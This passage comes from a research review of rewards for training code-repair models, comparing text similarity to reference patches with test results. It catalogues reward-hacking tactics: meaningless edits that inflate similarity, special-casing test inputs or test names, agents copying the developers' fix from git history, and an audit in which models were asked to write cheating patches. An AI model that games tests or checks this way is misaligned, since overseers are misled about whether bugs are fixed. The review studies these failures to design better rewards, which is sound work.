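Wang and colleagues conclude that text similarity below 0.5 tends to be an unreliable guide. This is plausible, but their direct evidence is weak. The cut-off improved the average by 0.2 points with the right files and 0.4 with retrieved files, which is four and eight attempts out of 2,000. Applying it to judged similarity made no consistent difference, from which the team infers that the judge's low scores are still informative. With differences this small, both patterns could be due to chance.

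The cut-off also means that a model gets no reward for fixing a bug in an unusual way. A correct patch with a similarity of 0.45 gets 0, the same as a no-op patch.

NVIDIA's follow-up, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), applied the threshold to whole groups instead of single patches. If none of a prompt's 16 rollouts scores above 0.5, that prompt has no effect on the update. The paper reports that such difficult prompts had made training less stable and less effective. Unlike the earlier cut-off, this rule leaves low scores unchanged in groups where at least one rollout scores above 0.5, so a patch at 0.45 still ranks above one at 0.10.

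### Repeating the result

Wei and colleagues released the prompt templates and reward function for the Llama experiment, but a team repeating it would have to supply its own training program and assemble its own set of issues and fixes. The NVIDIA experiment kept the text comparison but changed the base model, the data, the prompt length and the number of rollouts. Any of these changes could explain its smaller gain, as could a starting model that was already good at the task. A closer replication would train a model that has already learned the format, and would include an exact-match run to measure again the effect of grading patches by similarity.

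*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies text similarity to individual actions. Its training data consists of recorded sessions in which an expert agent works through a software task. The model is given the expert's last two rounds of actions and their results, reasons in writing and proposes the next action. The reward is the similarity between that action and the expert's. The model gets feedback at every step, so the reward is dense in the usual sense. The model also learns to imitate another agent's way of working instead of the developers' finished patch, so evidence about one kind of imitation isn't conclusive for the other.

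*Nemotron-Cascade 2* gives further evidence for rewards that don't run code, but not for text similarity. Most of its training problems had no working container, so GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged the patches. Training usually levelled off within 40 to 50 steps of 2,048 rollouts each, about a tenth of the rollouts in the Llama run. The average score over four runs rose from 41.9 to 44.3 percent in Agentless Mini, but only from 49.8 to 50.8 percent in OpenHands, where the model works as an agent. By the same estimate as before, a one-point gain is about one standard error, so it remains unclear whether training a model to write patches in a single reply helps it work as an agent.

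## Which reward gives the better model?

Tests probably give the better model when both rewards use the same tasks, but there is little evidence. No published study seems to have trained one model twice on the same tasks, once with text similarity and once by running the tests on every rollout. The closest comparison is in *BoostAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where a reward learned from test results beat a text-similarity reward by 2.7 points on SWE-bench Verified.

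### One model, two rewards

Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model specialised in code. They first fine-tuned it on patches that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for SWE-Gym tasks, keeping only the patches that passed the tests (about 35 percent). They then trained it on SWE-Gym using reinforcement learning with PPO, for 300 steps with 64 tasks per step and four rollouts per task.

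In one run, the reward was the BLEU score between the model's patch and the reference patch. Like `SequenceMatcher`, BLEU measures shared text, but it compares words instead of characters. In the other run, the reward came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict test results. To train the reward model, the team sampled four patches per task and ran the tests on them. Each patch's target score was based on whether it could be applied and what share of the tests it passed, with a penalty for long edits.

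The team evaluated the models on SWE-bench Verified and on Defects4J, a set of 835 bugs from 17 Java projects. The training data contained no Java.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 23.4% | 14.9% |
| BLEU reward | 35.6% | 13.8% |
| Reward learned from tests | 38.3% | 19.2% |

Both runs presumably started from the fine-tuned model in the first row. If so, training with BLEU added 12.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, about four fifths of the 14.9 points added by training with the test-based reward. On Java, the model trained with BLEU fixed about nine fewer bugs than it had before that training. It may have learned how Python developers word their fixes, which would help little in another language.

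Li and colleagues attribute BLEU's lower scores to the variety of correct fixes. In their analysis, 41 percent of the correctly fixed SWE-bench bugs had a patch that shared less than half of its tokens with the reference patch.

The team also tested both rewards with an extra model that divides the reward among the edited lines according to how much each line seems to matter. The gap between the two rewards then grew to 3.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.7 on Defects4J.

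### How firm is the gap?

The 2.7-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is about 13 tasks. The paper doesn't report how many tasks each model fixed that the other missed, but it does for a similar pair of models, one with the line-by-line component and one without. Between those two, 30 tasks changed from failed to fixed and 18 from fixed to failed, for a total of 48. If the BLEU model and the test-based model also differed on 48 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, and the gap would be about two standard errors.

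The Java result is more reliable. The gap is 5.4 points, or 45 bugs, which is three standard errors even when calculated as if each model had been tested on its own random sample of bugs.

Results also differ by chance between training runs. Three runs with the test-based reward varied by only 0.3 points, but the paper doesn't report the variation for the BLEU reward. For the 30 and 18 tasks above, it reports a p-value of 0.049, but the usual two-sided calculation gives about 0.08.

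Other features of the experiment limit what it says about live tests:

- Nobody ran the tests during reinforcement learning. The reward model made mistakes, ranking the better of two patches higher 82.4 percent of the time. Real test results might have trained a better model, or a worse one if all-or-nothing scores left too many groups without a signal.
- The reward model read only the patch, without the issue or the surrounding code. It could therefore judge whether a patch looked like patches that pass, but not whether it solved the problem described. Giving the reward model the full context lowered the complete system's score from 40.7 to 38.9 percent.
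- The test-based reward penalised long edits, and the paper describes no such penalty for BLEU. Some of the gap could come from the penalty.

Both rewards gave partial credit, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the evidence used, text or tests, than Wei and colleagues' comparison of similarity with exact matching. But it used the same small set of tasks for both rewards, so similarity did not benefit from the millions of fixes without tests that it could have used.

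Some other experiments have compared test rewards with graded rewards that don't measure text similarity. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) used a model to grade rollouts against a rubric, a list of criteria. Starting from the same checkpoint, training with the rubric beat training on test results alone by 2.7 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points for a 30-billion-parameter one. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found that a learned judge did about as well as tests on four benchmarks other than SWE-bench Verified.

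*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) compared a binary reward with one that gave half credit to repairs that ran but were incomplete. With the binary reward, the share of repairs that compiled and were judged correct fell from 48.0 to 47.5 percent, and the share that compiled at all fell from 87.8 to 84.3 percent. Binary scores can therefore hold a model back. But these results offer little support for text-similarity rewards, because a capable judge's grade carries information about correctness that a count of matching characters lacks.

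### What test rewards achieve by themselves

Training with test results as the only reward can roughly double a model's resolve rate. Together AI trained DeepSWE this way from Qwen3-32B, a model that already reasoned in writing, without supervised fine-tuning first. Over 200 steps on about 4,500 tasks, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23 percent to 42.2 percent, the latter averaged over 16 runs. None of the training tasks came from projects in the benchmark.

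Some of those 19 points may come from the agent learning to finish on time rather than to write better patches. The validation score counted a patch only if the agent submitted it, so the original model's low score may understate how many bugs it could fix, as the original Llama's did.

The choice of tasks mattered a lot. Together AI also tried two other task collections, SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, and saw only limited improvement, often because every rollout on a task failed. Li and colleagues gained 14.9 points on SWE-Gym with their graded reward. This fits the argument for partial credit on hard tasks, although their model had also benefited from earlier supervised training and wrote patches directly instead of working as an agent.

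A second study, *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025), separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of learning the command format. The team began with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which often wrote malformed commands. They selected 7,249 tasks from SWE-rebench, removing those whose tests gave inconsistent results across 50 runs and those that required the agent to guess a name. The model attempted each task ten times, and the team fine-tuned it on the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests.

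The team then trained the agent with reinforcement learning in two stages. The reward was 1 if the patch passed the tests and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for taking too many steps. The second stage doubled both the agent's context window, from about 65,000 to 131,000 tokens, and its step limit. The team tested the agent on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from May and June that it had not trained on.

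| Model | Verified, one attempt | Verified, at least one of ten | May tasks, one attempt | June tasks, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After fine-tuning on its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After the first stage | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After the second stage | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The step from the second row to the third shows the reward's effect most cleanly, because the team evaluated both models with the shorter text limit. The model had already practised the command format, yet it gained another 15.2 points. It also gained 14.0 and 10.2 points on the May and June tasks, so memorised benchmark answers can't explain the improvement. The second stage added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, partly because the evaluation allowed longer texts. It made no clear difference on the May and June sets,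 which are small (about 40 tasks each, judging by the percentages).

The share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts rose by 11.6 points in the first stage, so the agent learned to fix new bugs, not just to fix familiar ones more consistently. In NVIDIA's experiment with text similarity, the corresponding figure for four attempts barely changed. This difference doesn't establish that tests teach new repairs while similarity only makes old ones more reliable, because the NVIDIA model started from a much higher score and wrote each patch in a single reply. An agent can also learn to search the project better and to run its own fix before submitting it, and both help it fix new bugs.

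### 43.1 percent against 42.2 percent

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade-14B, trained on bug fixing without running code, scored 43.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE, which is more than twice as large and was trained with tests, scored 42.2 percent. Wang and colleagues present this comparison as evidence for their whole training method, but readers may take it as an answer to which reward is better.

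The reward is only one of many differences between the models:

| | Nemotron-Cascade-14B | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-32B |
| Examples from a stronger model | 127,000 repairs, plus examples of finding files and writing tests, from DeepSeek-R1-0528 | None |
| Earlier reinforcement learning by the same team | Human preferences, following instructions, mathematics, contest programming | None |
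| Reward for bug fixing | A language model's comparison with the reference patch | Selected tests pass |
| Method at evaluation | Fixed steps: find the files, then write a patch | An agent with up to 100 steps |
| Score before training on bug fixing | 39.6% | About 23% |
| Final score | 43.1%, average of 4 runs | 42.2%, average of 16 runs |

Supervised training alone brought Nemotron-Cascade to 34.5 percent, using examples from a teacher that scored 57.6 percent in the same kind of pipeline. The execution-free reward added at most the last 3.5 points. Without it, the model would have been 2.6 points behind DeepSWE instead of 0.9 ahead, but neither gap shows which reward improves a model more.

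The 3.5-point gain and DeepSWE's 19-point gain aren't comparable either. DeepSWE started with no training on the task, so it could improve easily, for example by learning to submit its work. Nemotron-Cascade had already learned its answer format from thousands of examples.

Chance could explain much of the difference in final scores. The standard error of Nemotron-Cascade's four-run average is between 0.5 and 0.8 points by the same estimate as in the previous section, not counting variation between training runs.

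Nor is the comparison really between text similarity and tests, because the judge that scored Nemotron-Cascade's patches had itself learned from test results.

The starting model and the software around it can matter more than any of these rewards. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), the newer Qwen-3.5-9B scored 42.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified inside the Claude Code agent before the paper's training began. That is about the same as DeepSWE, which is more than three times as large. Some of this may come from exposure to the benchmark's tasks, which had been public for longer when the newer model was trained.

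Comparing the results of Golubev and colleagues with those of Wei and colleagues raises similar problems, even though both teams trained models of about 70 billion parameters. Golubev's test-trained agent fixed 39.0 percent of the tasks and had to find the files itself. Wei's similarity-trained Llama fixed 34.8 percent when given the right files, or 41.0 percent when a program chose among 500 patches. Only the agent could run code before answering, and the two teams started from different models.

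### What developers chose next

Developers' later choices weakly suggest that test rewards give the better model. Among the bug-fixing systems that Masud and colleagues survey, SWE-Gym, DeepSWE and SWE-Swiss all rely mainly on tests, while Wei and colleagues' Llama is the example of using similarity instead. *SWE-Master* (2026) still gives a reward of 1 only if every required test passes.

Meta itself moved towards a design that requires checking whether each fix works. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model both plants bugs in code and tries to repair them. The reward for planting a bug depends on automatic checks that the bug is consistent and on how often the model repairs it. A similarity score alone can't provide that repair rate, because it has no threshold for counting a bug as fixed.

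Including the solve rate in the reward for planting bugs made little difference. The results were almost as good when the team rewarded the bug-planting role only for passing the consistency checks, with 1 for success and −1 for failure. The paper suggests that the solve rate, a single noisy number, gives the model too little information about what makes a bug suitably hard. This experiment varied the reward for making bugs, so it did not test whether tests or similarity would train the better solver.

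NVIDIA, by contrast, kept a language model as the judge for Nemotron-Cascade 2 because it couldn't run most of the training problems. A team's choice of reward depends heavily on which tasks it can run. Teams have far more runnable tasks now than in early 2025, which would make test rewards more popular even if both rewards trained equally good models.

### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would start with one open model that has already learned the answer format, so that gains from learning the format aren't mistaken for gains in fixing bugs. A model of about 14 billion parameters would be large enough to fix many bugs and small enough to train repeatedly. It would receive the relevant files and reply once with a patch, so differences in searching wouldn't affect the results and the similarity runs wouldn't need containers.

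Every run should use the same tasks, say 10,000 from SWE-rebench V2 with clear descriptions and reliable tests. The experimenters should not use either reward to select tasks, because dropping tasks on which every early attempt fails the tests would favour the test reward, and dropping those with low similarity would favour the similarity reward.

Two rewards are not enough, because similarity and tests differ both in their evidence and in their range of values. Four would separate the two:

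| Evidence | Graded | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Similarity from 0 to 1 | 1 if similarity exceeds a threshold, otherwise 0 |
| Tests | Share of fail-to-pass tests passed, or 0 if an old test breaks | 1 if every required test passes, otherwise 0 |

The threshold for binary similarity should accept as many of the starting model's patches as the tests do. Otherwise, one binary reward would produce more groups without a signal than the other. A fifth run that rewards only correct formatting would show how much the model improves when the reward ignores the content of its patches.

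The comparison needs two budgets. In the first, every run gets the same number of rollouts, which measures how much a model learns from each task. In the second, every run gets the same amount of money, and any money saved by using the similarity reward can go toward more rollouts and fixes that have no tests. The saving could be large. A run with 200 steps, 64 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task scores 204,800 patches. Testing them would take about 2,800 hours of server time at the average of 50 seconds per patch that Xu and colleagues measured. Building 10,000 new environments at the rate of SWE-rebench V2 would take another 8,200 hours, though a team could avoid this by downloading existing ones.

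Evaluation is harder to make fair, because resolve rates are also measured with tests. Training on developers' tests prepares a model for the same kind of check, which misses the same kinds of errors. The evaluation should therefore add tests by independent programmers who haven't seen any of the models' patches, and reviewers should read a sample of patches without knowing which reward produced them. The tasks should be newer than the starting model's training data and come from projects that aren't in the training set.

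About 2,000 evaluation tasks would be enough to detect a difference of two points. If two models get different results on a tenth of the tasks, as in the example from Li and colleagues, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.4 points with 500 tasks to 0.7 with 2,000. The experimenters should also train at least three models per reward, since chance variation between training runs could be larger than the effect they want to measure.

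Test rewards might produce the better model when both methods get the same number of rollouts, while similarity rewards might do so when both get the same budget. In that case, a lab with plenty of runnable tasks should train on tests, and a lab without them should train on similarity. This advice would apply only to models that answer in one reply. Similarity rewards save much less money when the model works as an agent, so the experimenters would have to repeat the comparison for agents.

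## How can a model score well on similarity without fixing the bug?

A similarity reward can give a high score to a patch that leaves the bug in place, and a model can learn to exploit this. The reward can also give a low score to a patch that fixes the bug in an unusual way, which steers the model away from fixes that work. This is why Wei and colleagues worry that their reward may keep a model from exploring equivalent solutions.

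### Credit for wrong patches

Wei and colleagues saw a model start editing every file in the prompt during training on similarity. Most of the other bad habits in this table are inferred from how the score works, and a model may or may not learn them.

| Habit | Basis | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the code unchanged | Follows from the formula if the program compares whole files | Compare changes, and give a no-op patch 0 |
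| Making a meaningless edit in the right place | Follows from the formula | Put both versions in a standard layout first |
| Making the easy changes and omitting the decisive one | Follows from the formula | Average the scores of the files (a partial remedy) |
| Writing most of a patch that no tool can apply | Follows from the formula if the program compares raw text | Give an unparseable patch −1 |
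| Imitating the developers' comments | Follows from the formula | Remove comments before comparing |
| Collecting credit for accidental matches | Follows from the formula | Ignore low scores |
| Editing every file in the prompt | Observed in training on similarity | Add related files that need no change |
| Looking up the developers' fix | Observed in agents whose work was scored with tests | Remove the project's history and spare copies of its code |

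Wang and colleagues give 0 to a patch that leaves the code identical to the original, but a model can easily get around this rule. In the running example, where the developers changed `if x > 0:` to `if x >= 0:`, a model could write `if x > 0 :` instead. The extra space has no effect on the program, but the code is no longer identical, so the rule doesn't apply. The new line has 9 of its 10 characters in common with the developers' line and scores 0.90, more than the correct but differently worded fix. With the deleted line and six lines of context included, the patch scores over 0.99.

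A formatter, a program that rewrites code in a standard layout, would remove the extra space and show that the patch does nothing. A formatter wouldn't help if the model made another harmless change, such as renaming a variable near the bug.

Partial fixes are harder to catch. In *AgenticRepair*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) describe a security flaw in md4c, a program that reads Markdown text. The program used memory that still held bytes from earlier use. The fix they show adds a bounds check, clears a data structure, and replaces `malloc` with `calloc` in another file. Both functions reserve memory, but only `calloc` clears it first. Fu and colleagues trace the leftover bytes to the `malloc` call.

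The three new lines have 68, 33 and 34 characters. A model that reproduces the first two and leaves `malloc` unchanged matches 101 of the 135 characters, so its new lines score 202/236, or 0.86, even though the leftover bytes are still there. Scoring the two files separately and averaging would lower this to 0.50, but only because the missing line is in its own file. If all three changes were in one file, the score would stay at 0.86.

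A patch can also resemble the reference and be unusable. If the scoring program compares raw text, a patch that reproduces the first 80 percent of the developers' patch and then stops scores 0.89, although no tool could apply it. Of the 80 failures that Fu and colleagues analysed, 53 were patches in an invalid format, many of them cut short. Wang and colleagues remove the incentive to write such patches by giving a reward of −1 to any patch that can't be parsed.

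A well-formed patch can still contain code that won't run. If a model writes the developers' line without the final colon, Python rejects the whole file, but the line scores 18/19, or 0.95. A trainer could catch this particular error by checking the finished file's syntax, which doesn't require installing the project or running tests.

A model can also raise its similarity score by imitating comments. In the earlier example, a model that wrote the correct line without the developers' 60-character comment scored only 0.25. Suppose another model writes the failed fix `if x >= 1:` under its own 60-character comment, and 50 of those characters match the developers' comment because both repeat a phrase from the issue. It scores 118/140, or 0.84. With the comments removed, the correct line scores higher, at 1.00, though the wrong one still scores 0.90. However, removing comments also means that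 changes to documentation are no longer rewarded.

A model can also raise its score by using the names the developers would have chosen. This is mostly harmless, because maintainers generally want new code to follow the project's conventions. It becomes a problem when a group contains a wrong patch with familiar names and a correct one with unfamiliar names.

### Why the model edited every file

The habit that Wei and colleagues observed came from their data. In the early experiments, each prompt contained only the files that the developers had changed, so the model never saw a file it should leave alone. Training with test rewards on the same prompts would probably have taught it the same habit.

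The related files in the later prompts let the reward penalise the habit, because an unnecessary edit adds text with no counterpart in the reference patch. If the program scores all the changes as one text, a model that reproduces the developers' 300-character change but also adds 60 characters to another file scores 0.91 (600/660) instead of 1.

With suitable prompts, a similarity reward discourages unnecessary edits more reliably than a test reward does. A test reward penalises an unnecessary edit only if it breaks something that a test checks.

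### Correct patches that look different

Good fixes often look very different from the developers' fixes. Fu and colleagues ran their repair system, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on 300 security flaws in C and C++ projects. It submitted 298 patches and repaired 220 of the flaws, but none of the patches was identical to the reference.

Partial overlap is the number of changed lines that appear in both the system's patch and the developers' patch, divided by the number that appear in either. Across the 298 patches, the average was 0.12 and the median 0.09. Only two patches reached 0.70, so at least 218 of the 220 successful repairs fell below that level. The same calculation for files gave an average of 0.58, so the system often edited the same files as the developers but wrote different code in them.

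A typical similarity reward would be higher than these figures. Two lines that differ by one character count as completely different here, whereas `SequenceMatcher` would count the characters they share. Even when whole lines are compared, an overlap of 0.12 corresponds to about 0.21 on the 2*M*/*T* scale. The averages also include failed patches, which tended to be longer. A repair counted as successful if the code compiled and the original attack ran without a memory error, so some of the 220 may have damaged the program in other ways.

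The result matters because trainers rely heavily on comparisons with a reference in security work. Masud and colleagues list similarity among the main rewards for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, since reliable tests are often missing there. If most successful repairs look unlike the reference, a similarity reward will often rank them below failed patches that look more like it.

Exact copies of the developers' fix are also rare on ordinary bugs. SWE-bench (2025) reported on its website how often patches submitted to its leaderboard contain that fix. The check removes comment lines, ignores extra files the model edited, and looks for every part of the developers' fix in the submitted patch. On SWE-bench Verified, the average submission contained the fix for 6.7 percent of tasks, about 34 of 500. The highest share was 13 percent, excluding one submission that had been uploaded wrongly.

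The count covers both failed and successful patches, but it still limits how many successful patches could contain the developers' fix. A system that resolves half the tasks has 250 successful patches. Even at the highest match rate, at most 65 of them could contain that fix, so at least 185 solve the problem with different text. Many of those may differ only slightly, but the 41 percent in Li and colleagues' BoostAPR analysis shows that large differences are also common.

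Ignoring scores below 0.5, as Wang and colleagues did, stops a model from learning from accidental matches between bad patches. But it makes the problem worse for unusual fixes, and it still rewards a wrong patch that scores 0.95.

### How well similarity predicts test results

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) measures most directly how well similarity predicts whether a patch is correct. Ugare and Chandra took 200 patches that an agent using Gemini 3 Pro had written for SWE-bench Verified, half of which passed the tests. They compared each patch with the reference using the same Python module as Wei and colleagues, and predicted that a patch was correct if its similarity exceeded a threshold.

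The best similarity threshold, 0.4, correctly classified 73 percent of the patches, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Similarity therefore helps predict correctness, but the threshold still misclassified 54 of the 200 patches. The 73 percent is also somewhat inflated because, as Ugare and Chandra point out, they chose the threshold using the same patches.

Errors at this rate matter more when few patches are correct. If only 20 of 100 patches are correct, and the score correctly classifies 73 percent of both the correct and the wrong patches, it would accept about 15 correct patches and 22 wrong ones, so most accepted patches would be wrong. The paper doesn't report the two rates separately, so this example assumes they are equal.

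GRPO uses similarity to rank patches, without a threshold, but the accuracy figure limits the ranking too. Let *a* be the best accuracy that any threshold can reach on an equal mix of correct and wrong patches. At every threshold, the share of correct patches above it exceeds the share of wrong ones by at most 2*a* − 1, here 46 percentage points. It follows that the chance of a random correct patch outscoring a random wrong one is at most

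$$1 - 2(1-a)^2 = 1 - 2 \times 0.27^2 \approx 0.85$$

If Ugare and Chandra's search came close to the best threshold, a wrong patch would score at least as high as a correct one in about 15 percent of pairs or more.

The error rate might be higher than this in training because GRPO compares patches for the same task, while the 200 patches came from different tasks. An easy task often has a short fix that most programmers would write in a similar way, so some of the link between similarity and correctness may come from task difficulty. That part wouldn't help GRPO choose between attempts at one task. The error rate might also be lower, because a weaker model makes cruder mistakes than Gemini 3 Pro, such as editing the wrong file, and those are easier to catch with similarity.

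Much of the information that similarity misses is in the text. Ugare and Chandra also gave language models the problem description and the two patches, and asked them to judge in a single reply whether the patches were equivalent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 80 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 was right 86 percent of the time.

Some mistakes don't show in the patches at all. Ugare and Chandra collected pairs of patches that looked alike but had different test results, with a text similarity above 0.3 and a high similarity rating from a language model. In one pair from Django, both patches try to print a year as two digits. One of them uses this expression:

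```
format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
```

The patch's use of `format` works in ordinary Python. But in the file being edited, `format` refers to a Django function that expects a date, so the patch crashes. That function is defined outside the patch, so comparing the texts of two patches can't reveal the mistake.

The paper's accuracy figures imply that there were about 70 of these misleading pairs. Opus 4.5 wrongly judged about 15 of them equivalent, even though it could read the whole project and its tests. Since Ugare and Chandra selected the pairs for difficulty, we can't infer from them how common such cases are.

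Similarity looks more useful in an experiment from *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026). For each task in SWE-bench Verified, a model wrote 16 patches, and a program chose the one with the highest average `SequenceMatcher` score against the other 15, without using a reference patch.

| How the program chose among 16 patches | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
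|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Highest similarity to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Highest similarity to a patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged by GPT-5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Highest score from GPT-5, with no patch for comparison | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Perfect choice, using the benchmark's tests | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Choosing among a model's patches by text similarity closed about a third of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one. A model's correct patches evidently tend to resemble each other more than its wrong ones do. This is only indirectly relevant to training, because a patch that resembles the model's other attempts may not resemble the developers' fix.

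Adding a stronger model's patch as a reference helped only slightly, and GPT-5 judged patches a little better without one. Raghavendra and colleagues explain that a judge comparing patches with a reference can underrate correct fixes written in a different style. Claude's reference patch could also be wrong, which happens much less often with a merged fix.

### Shortcuts that earn nothing

A similarity reward does remove some opportunities to cheat. A model trained on tests can earn the full reward by exploiting a weakness in the tests. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict this kind of behaviour before training begins, gives examples from programming problems. In one, a function should calculate the smallest number of steps to reach a result. The model's version returns 0 if the input is 1 and otherwise returns the input unchanged, so it passes any test whose answer equals the input.

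Under a similarity reward, that shortcut would score poorly because it has little in common with a reference solution that does the calculation. So would a patch that checks for the inputs used in the tests and returns the expected answers, since the special cases add to *T* but match little in the developers' patch and so add little to *M*. The model can't improve its score by editing the test files either, because the program doesn't run them. It would have to alter the reference patch, which the trainer can make inaccessible.

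The highest possible score is also safer with a similarity reward than with a test reward, because only the developers' own text gets a similarity of 1. Many patches can get 1 from a test reward, including some that exploit the tests.

An agent may still reach that maximum by finding the answer instead of working it out. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents did this during both training and evaluation. On a Django task, an agent used a Git command to view the developers' fix in the project's history, then made the same change. In another environment, an agent copied the missing code from a leftover build folder. The team removed the revealing history, the build folders and other copies of the code.

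Those environments scored agents with tests, but a copied fix would earn full marks for similarity too. A similarity reward would even score the copy higher than an original fix that passed the same tests, because only the copy would match the reference exactly. Wei and colleagues' model couldn't look anything up because it ran no commands.

The model could still have memorised a fix. The training issues come from public projects, and a language model may have been trained on their solutions before reinforcement learning began. Removing files from the container wouldn't prevent this, and the similarity reward would score a memorised fix higher than an equally good new one. An unusually high rate of exact matches would be a warning sign. SWE-bench plans to question any leaderboard submission with a rate above 20 percent, and a trainer could track the same figure during training.

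## How can a patch pass the tests without fixing the bug?

In the running example, a condition should accept zero and every positive integer, but the three tests try only 0, 5 and −3. A model could write `if x in (0, 5):`, which passes all three tests and earns the full reward but rejects every positive integer except 5.

A false pass occurs when an incorrect patch passes the tests. The opposite error, a false failure, occurs when a correct patch fails them. Researchers usually call these errors false positives and false negatives.

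### Asking a model to cheat

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how easily a model can deliberately produce false passes. For each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from Django and the astronomy library Astropy, Rajan gave an attacking model the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' patch. Rajan then asked it to write up to three different patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem.

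A patch that passes may simply be correct, so Rajan checked every passing patch in two steps:

1. A program compares the changed lines with the developers' lines, ignoring spacing and comments. A patch that matches doesn't count.
2. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The script runs twice on the developers' version, to drop inputs whose results vary, and once on the attacker's version. The task counts as hackable if any remaining result differs.

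With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 patches passed, on 14 tasks. The first step eliminated three of those tasks because their passing patches were equivalent to the developers' fix. One was the Django login issue, where the attacker's patch differed from the developers' two lines only in using `return None` instead of `return`. The other 11 tasks, 22.4 percent of the tasks tested, each had at least one passing patch that behaved differently from the developers' fix. The June version lacked these checks and reported 28.6 percent.

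A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, raised the rate to 57.8 percent, averaged over three runs.

| Attacker | Behaves differently on any input tried | Behaves differently on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the developers' patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last row is closest to training, where the model doesn't see the developers' patch. Even in that row, the attacker saw the tests, which a model in training normally doesn't.

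A patch can behave differently without being wrong, because two good fixes can disagree about cases that the issue leaves open. In one Astropy task, a function annotated as returning `None` caused an error. The attacker's patch handled that case correctly, but it also applied to functions annotated with the text `'None'`, which the issue never mentions. Another Astropy patch was plainly a cheat, because it checked which functions were running and applied the fix only if it found the names of two particular tests.

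A person read all of Sonnet 4's passing patches and found clear cheats on 8 of the 49 tasks, or 16.3 percent. Nobody read the patches from Sonnet 5.5, so the 57.8 percent figure hasn't been checked this way. The scripts can also miss real differences, since they test only a dozen inputs.

### False passes in real training data

Models in training are usually not told to cheat, so they should produce false passes less often than an attacker does. Rajan looked for false passes in SWE-smith's public collection of 5,016 agent trajectories, which are recordings of complete attempts. SWE-smith's creators had used it to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. The training was supervised, but the tests acted like a reward because the creators kept only trajectories whose patches passed.

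Rajan's scripts gave a result for 873 patches whose text differed from the reference, one per task:

| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved differently on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaved differently on a case the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

Of the 169 patches in the second row, Opus 5.5 judged 60 to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless (for example, because they returned the same items in another order) and 18 unclear. A second model, which did not see these verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and flagged 32 more. The rate of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4 percent if both models must agree and 10.5 percent if either is enough. No person labelled any of these cases. The reviewers and the model that wrote the scripts were all Claude models, so they may miss the same errors.

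Some of the wrong fixes were special cases written for the tests. One patch checked for the random seeds the tests used and returned answers from a stored table. Others look more like ordinary carelessness. For example, one patch removed security checks from a service that issues login tokens.

Rajan found lower rates of wrong fixes in two other public collections, 5.4 percent of 485 patches from R2E-Gym and 2.3 percent of 384 from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. For two of the nine wrong fixes in NVIDIA's collection, the tests covered only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the issue could earn the full reward.

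Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, report a much higher rate. They collected 1,854 distinct passing patches that Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, had written for SWE-Gym tasks, and found that 26.1 percent were wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models called it incorrect and a script gave the same result on the original code and the developers' fix but a different result on the patch. The figure therefore includes only patches that broke something that had worked before.

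The studies used different tasks and rules, but a difference in the models' success rates can also produce a gap this large. Suppose the tests pass all correct patches and 5 percent of wrong ones. If a model writes 40 correct patches in 100, the tests also pass 3 of the 60 wrong ones, so 7 percent of passing patches are wrong. If it writes only 10 correct patches, the tests pass 4.5 of the 90 wrong ones on average, so 31 percent of passing patches are wrong. The same tests are therefore a less reliable reward on tasks the model rarely solves.

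Patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug also inflate benchmark scores. In *Probe to Generate* (2026), stronger tests lowered the resolve rates of ten leading agents on SWE-bench Verified by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points.

### Correct patches that fail

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or 82 tasks:

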